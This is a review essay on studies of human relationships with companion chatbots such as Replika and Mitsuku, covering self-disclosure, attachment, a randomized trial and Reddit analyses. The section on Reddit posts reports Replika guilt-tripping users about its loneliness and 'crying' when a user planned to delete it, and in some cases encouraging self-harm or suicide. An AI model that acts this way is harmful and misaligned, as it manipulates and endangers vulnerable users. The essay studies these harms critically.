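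Brandtzæg and colleagues say they found participants mainly through Facebook and Reddit communities, so even the newcomers, like the first 18 participants, had probably been interested enough in Replika to look for others who used it.

The 2021 interviewees were different people, but the same team questioned them with the same theory in mind, and researchers who ask about disclosure are likely to hear about it. Support from other teams is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among the four papers. Dogruel and colleagues provide some support. Their 12 users also described stages similar to those of human relationships, with self-disclosure deepening the intimacy, although these researchers also started from theories of human relationships.

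## How the findings compare with other evidence, and how they were received

In the same year as Skjuve's first paper, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis published a study of the chatbot Mitsuku that seemed to contradict it. They asked 118 people, mostly students according to Tilburg University, to get to know Mitsuku in seven conversations over three weeks. Each conversation lasted at least five minutes, and afterwards the participants answered questions such as how much they liked Mitsuku and how much they had told it. Xie and Pentina report that all the indicators of a relationship fell, and that Croes and Antheunis concluded that humans cannot make friends with AI.

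The Norwegian team replied that the two studies differed in both their users and their chatbot. Skjuve's interviewees had found Replika themselves, whereas the Tilburg participants talked to Mitsuku because a researcher had asked them to. Mitsuku, which Steve Worswick developed in 2005, was also older technology.

This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves open whether the difference in chatbots or the difference in users mattered. If it was the chatbot, better software should win over most people who try it, but if it was the users, it may do little for people who were not looking for company. The studies also differed in length. Seven five-minute conversations total 35 minutes, and few human friendships would develop far in that time.

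### What people told Mitsuku

Croes, Antheunis and colleagues (2022), in *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, went back to the logs of 60 randomly chosen participants, 420 conversations in all. They split the text into single statements and coded each one for disclosure, questions and humour, among other things. They rated the intimacy of each disclosure using Altman and Taylor's layers, from 1 (biographical facts) to 3 (fears and other core matters).

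Participants disclosed something in 25 percent of their statements and Mitsuku in 23 percent, but the participants' disclosures were more intimate (1.63 against 1.20). The researchers' conclusion that Mitsuku did not reciprocate what people told it is slightly too strong, since they coded 9 percent of its statements as reciprocal disclosure, against 16 percent for participants. They also counted answering a question as reciprocal, so participants were likely to score higher because Mitsuku asked more questions.

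More surprisingly, participants reported in the questionnaires that they disclosed less as the weeks passed, but in the logs neither the share of their statements that disclosed something nor the intimacy of those disclosures changed significantly. Perhaps they felt that they were telling Mitsuku less because they had stopped enjoying it. Or perhaps the conversations got shorter, which would reduce how much they disclosed in total without changing the share. The 2026 study *Tailored to you* uses both kinds of measure, so it can better distinguish what people say from what they think they have said.

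The logs give some support to Skjuve's amended theory, which does not require mutual disclosure. Participants disclosed more when Mitsuku asked more questions, and more intimately when its questions were more intimate. How much Mitsuku disclosed about itself had no clear relation to how intimately participants disclosed. But participants kept disclosing at about the same rate while their liking for Mitsuku fell, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the theory in which disclosure itself brings people closer.

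### Giving Replika to people who had not chosen it

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came close to distinguishing between the two explanations in the Norwegian reply. They recruited 183 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. 155 people finished the study.

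Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 had continued using the chatbot after the study and six were still using it. Of the word-game players, 40 had continued playing and 26 were still playing. Most of the Replika users lost interest even though their chatbot was far more capable than Mitsuku and they had talked to it for about three hours. This suggests that the difference between the users explains much of the disagreement, and that the Norwegian findings describe the minority who like having a chatbot companion.

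However, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. This was a sensible precaution, but it discouraged the self-disclosure that, according to social penetration theory, brings people closer. The trial is therefore a better test of whether people take to Replika than of whether confiding in it creates a bond.

The trial also tested the benefits that Skjuve's interviewees described. Across the three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, support and belonging) or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. It also barely measured self-understanding, which many interviewees mentioned as a benefit, because only one of the 18 questions about social health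 concerned it.

A result from within the Replika group is more troubling for interview studies. The more humanlike people considered Replika, the more they believed that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. By day 21 the correlation was 0.71, which is very strong for a study of this kind. But these people did not score higher on the social health scale. The researchers compared average scores rather than changes over time, so the test was not ideal. Still, the Norwegian evidence on wellbeing consists almost entirely of what users believed Replika had done for them, and in the trial such beliefs were a poor guide to measured social health.

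Other results fit the Norwegian findings better. People who began with a stronger wish for company were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, whereas lonelier people were not. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* similarly concluded that deeper social needs helped draw people to Replika. The Replika users also reported a greater wish for company than the word-game players after one and two weeks, though not after three. This is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the chatbot was replacing other people.

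### Four weeks with an unfamiliar chatbot

Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion on Replika or Character.ai. Then 110 of them talked once a week to Study Bot, a plain chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 84 were still taking part in the fourth week.

People's opinions of their own companions strongly predicted their opinions of Study Bot. Most of their ratings of Study Bot moved further from their ratings of their own companion in the second week, then moved closer again. On a seven-point scale, they rated the depth of their disclosure to Study Bot about one point lower than to their own companion at the start, and about half a point lower at the end.

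This supports the Norwegian finding that bonds form gradually and not always steadily. It also supports the view that bonds depend heavily on the user, because people who already had an AI companion warmed within four conversations to a chatbot with hardly any personality. They had presumably learned what to expect from such a relationship and how to get it.

The survey gives less support to social penetration theory. Hwang and colleagues tested a sequence in which people first feel they have a social relationship with the chatbot and then engage with it and disclose more. When they reversed the order, about half of the statistical paths were no longer significant. If the first order is right, people confide because they already feel close, whereas Altman and Taylor thought confiding helped to create the closeness. But the survey asked everything at one time, so it cannot establish which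 came first.

Skjuve's list of helpful qualities has more direct support. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people talked to general chatbots such as ChatGPT in a social and emotional way. They grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they said it helped that the chatbot was understanding and did not judge them. Skjuve's interviewees said much the same about Replika, so the finding is not limited to one app or research team.

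*Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a student thesis based on 11 case studies, contrasts laboratory studies of groups with studies of individuals in ordinary life, and argues that standard analyses describe friendship badly. The trial illustrates this problem, because six people who kept using Replika hardly affect the average for a group of 78, even though they are the people Skjuve would have wanted to interview.

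### When Replika seems to need its user

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) point out in *Too human and not human enough* that the first Norwegian study identified no worrying harm to mental health. They add that its data came from spring 2019, before Luka made Replika more immersive and put some of its free features behind a subscription. For their own study, they searched Replika's Reddit forum for words related to mental health and analysed 582 relevant posts by 500 users, from June 2017 to April 2021.

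Users described negative experiences in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts containing both. The posts came from a search for words such as "depressed" and "panic attack", which will find people in distress, so the counts don't show that Replika harmed more people than it helped. Some users did suffer badly, though, and explained how in their posts.

The features that helped people could also hurt them. Replika told users that it was lonely and missed them, which made them feel valued but also guilty. One user imagined Replika sitting by her phone, waiting. Another said that it "began to cry" when told that the user planned to delete it. Some Replikas claimed to be depressed, and users who were depressed themselves worried that they had caused this. Others called Replika "clingy" or compared it to an abusive partner, but kept talking to it.

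Laestadius and colleagues call this emotional dependence, a term from research on couples for staying in a relationship despite the distress it causes. They distinguish it from dependence on social media because these users tried to see things from Replika's side and sometimes put its supposed needs before their own.

A few of the people Brandtzæg and colleagues interviewed described a milder version of this, saying they would have felt guilty about leaving Replika. But the researchers' idea of a personalised friendship centres on the user's needs, while some Reddit users had come to put Replika's needs at the centre of the relationship. Their posts also complicate Turkle's complaint that technology offers intimacy without the demands of reciprocity, because these users faced many demands from Replika, even though the program had no actual needs.

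Replika also sometimes responded badly when people most relied on it. It called one user in a crisis "boring", and some users posted screenshots in which it encouraged self-harm or suicide. Some users found such replies funny, but Replika's unhelpful answers made things worse for one user who was close to self-harm and had nobody else to talk to. The Norwegian interviewees complained about the same kind of clumsy conversation, but mostly found it annoying. A bad reply seems to do more harm when the user is in greater need of help.

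Changes to the app caused distress of another kind. Distraught posts became more common after each major update, and the worst disruption came in late 2020, when Luka moved free features into its paid version. One user accused the developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely people. The reaction in February 2023, when Luka removed erotic role-play, had a clear precedent in several years of complaints on the forum.

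Lonely users generally wrote that they were lonely before they found Replika, which counts against the idea that the app had isolated them. But a single post doesn't show what happens to someone over the following year. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study, led by Aalto University in Finland, of AI companions' effects over two years. Relationships seemed to go through stages like those of close human relationships, as Skjuve's model would suggest. The companions gave comfort in the short term but could later draw people away from important human relationships. The stable stage may therefore be less benign than the 2021 interviews suggested, at least for some users.

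The Aalto paper, by Yunhao Yuan, Talayeh Aledavood and colleagues, appeared at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. According to Forum Nordic's *AI companions a false friend for the lonely*, the paper recommends that developers limit session length, monitor users for dependency and refer people to professional help.

### Is it attachment?

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Impram, Szabo and colleagues question whether such bonds amount to attachment. The word has a narrower meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain how children relate to their parents. A child stays near an attachment figure, seeks comfort from that person when something is wrong, otherwise uses the relationship as a secure base for exploring, and becomes distressed when separated.

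Xie and Pentina applied this theory to interviews with 14 Replika users. Nine said they felt some attachment, and four of those felt deeply attached or even addicted. One man had spent months building up two Replikas and felt no connection to either, because they were "merely programs". Most of the 14 had downloaded the app because they were lonely, often during the pandemic, whereas most people in Skjuve's first study had been curious. The pandemic may explain the difference, but curiosity may not be the usual reason for starting.

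Xie and Pentina tested for separation distress by asking people how they would feel if they had to stop using Replika. The Reddit posts are better evidence because their writers had actually lost something. But people can be very upset at losing something they are not attached to in Bowlby's sense, such as a job or a favourite television series. The secure base is harder to demonstrate. Skjuve's interviewee who became more comfortable with other people after getting used to Replika is a possible example, but one person's recollection is weak evidence.

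If the reviewers' doubts are justified, they seriously weaken Xie and Pentina's explanation but affect the Norwegian studies less. Those studies describe people as becoming attached to Replika, but their account is based on disclosure, trust and rewards, and it would still hold if "attached" meant only that people had grown fond of the chatbot.

### How other researchers have used the studies

Researchers on both sides of the Mitsuku disagreement have drawn on the Norwegian work. Croes and colleagues cite Skjuve's first study to explain why disclosure did not increase in their own logs, using the same theory that has been used to explain why people became close to Replika. They argue that relationships can slow down or reverse depending on their rewards and drawbacks, and that trust may not have developed because Mitsuku disclosed too little.

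Laestadius and colleagues cited the same study as evidence that Replika benefits people. They also cited its finding, which points towards their own, that users who had become attached worried about the grief they would feel if they lost access. Xie and Pentina objected that studies of this kind described relationships with chatbots without explaining the mechanism behind them.

Guingrich and Graziano cite the 2022 longitudinal study for the claim that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. That figure is surprisingly exact, given that the study's abstract emphasises how much people varied. It helped to justify a trial of only three weeks, which would have been too short for anyone who needed two months.

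They also report that the "new" users in the two Norwegian longitudinal studies could have been using Replika for up to eight weeks when the research began, so some participants must have described their first weeks from memory, much as the 2021 interviewees did. The longitudinal studies are still better evidence about timing than the 2021 study, but by less than their design suggests. They too would have missed anyone who gave up after a few days.

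### What Skjuve and Brandtzæg say now

Skjuve received the King's Gold Medal for her research in 2026. That September, forskning.no reported the award in an article that the University of Oslo produced and paid for, so the article is a good source for Skjuve's views but not for an independent judgement of her work.

She told the university's writer that she was most surprised by how real the relationships were to her informants, who talked about Replika as if it were a person. According to the article, there were 50 informants, and all of them had developed a close relationship with the chatbot. This description fits the first study better than the later ones, which recruited people while their relationships were still forming. The research supports her view that the feelings are real. It also supports her view that the relationships are real, if one party's experience is enough to make a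 relationship.

The article also describes an imagined friend who remembers everything the reader has said. Skjuve's participants did not have this with Replika, whose bad memory was one of the main complaints in the Norwegian interviews. Better memory may make newer companions easier to become attached to, but the studies of 2019 to 2021 cannot show by how much.

According to a photo caption, children and young people should stay well away from services designed for close relationships because the research shows how strongly these services can affect vulnerable people at a formative age. But none of the four papers was intended as a study of children, so the advice is a precaution rather than one of their findings. It still seems sensible, especially given the Reddit posts about self-harm.

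Brandtzæg's recent public comments have been more about AI in general than about Replika. In *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, Jaere reports Brandtzæg's view that AI formulates thoughts for people so well that it weakens their judgement and critical thinking. Brandtzæg argues that people can largely avoid social media but not AI, because companies have built it into word processors, email and online newspapers. By contrast, the people he interviewed about friendship had chosen Replika and could delete it.
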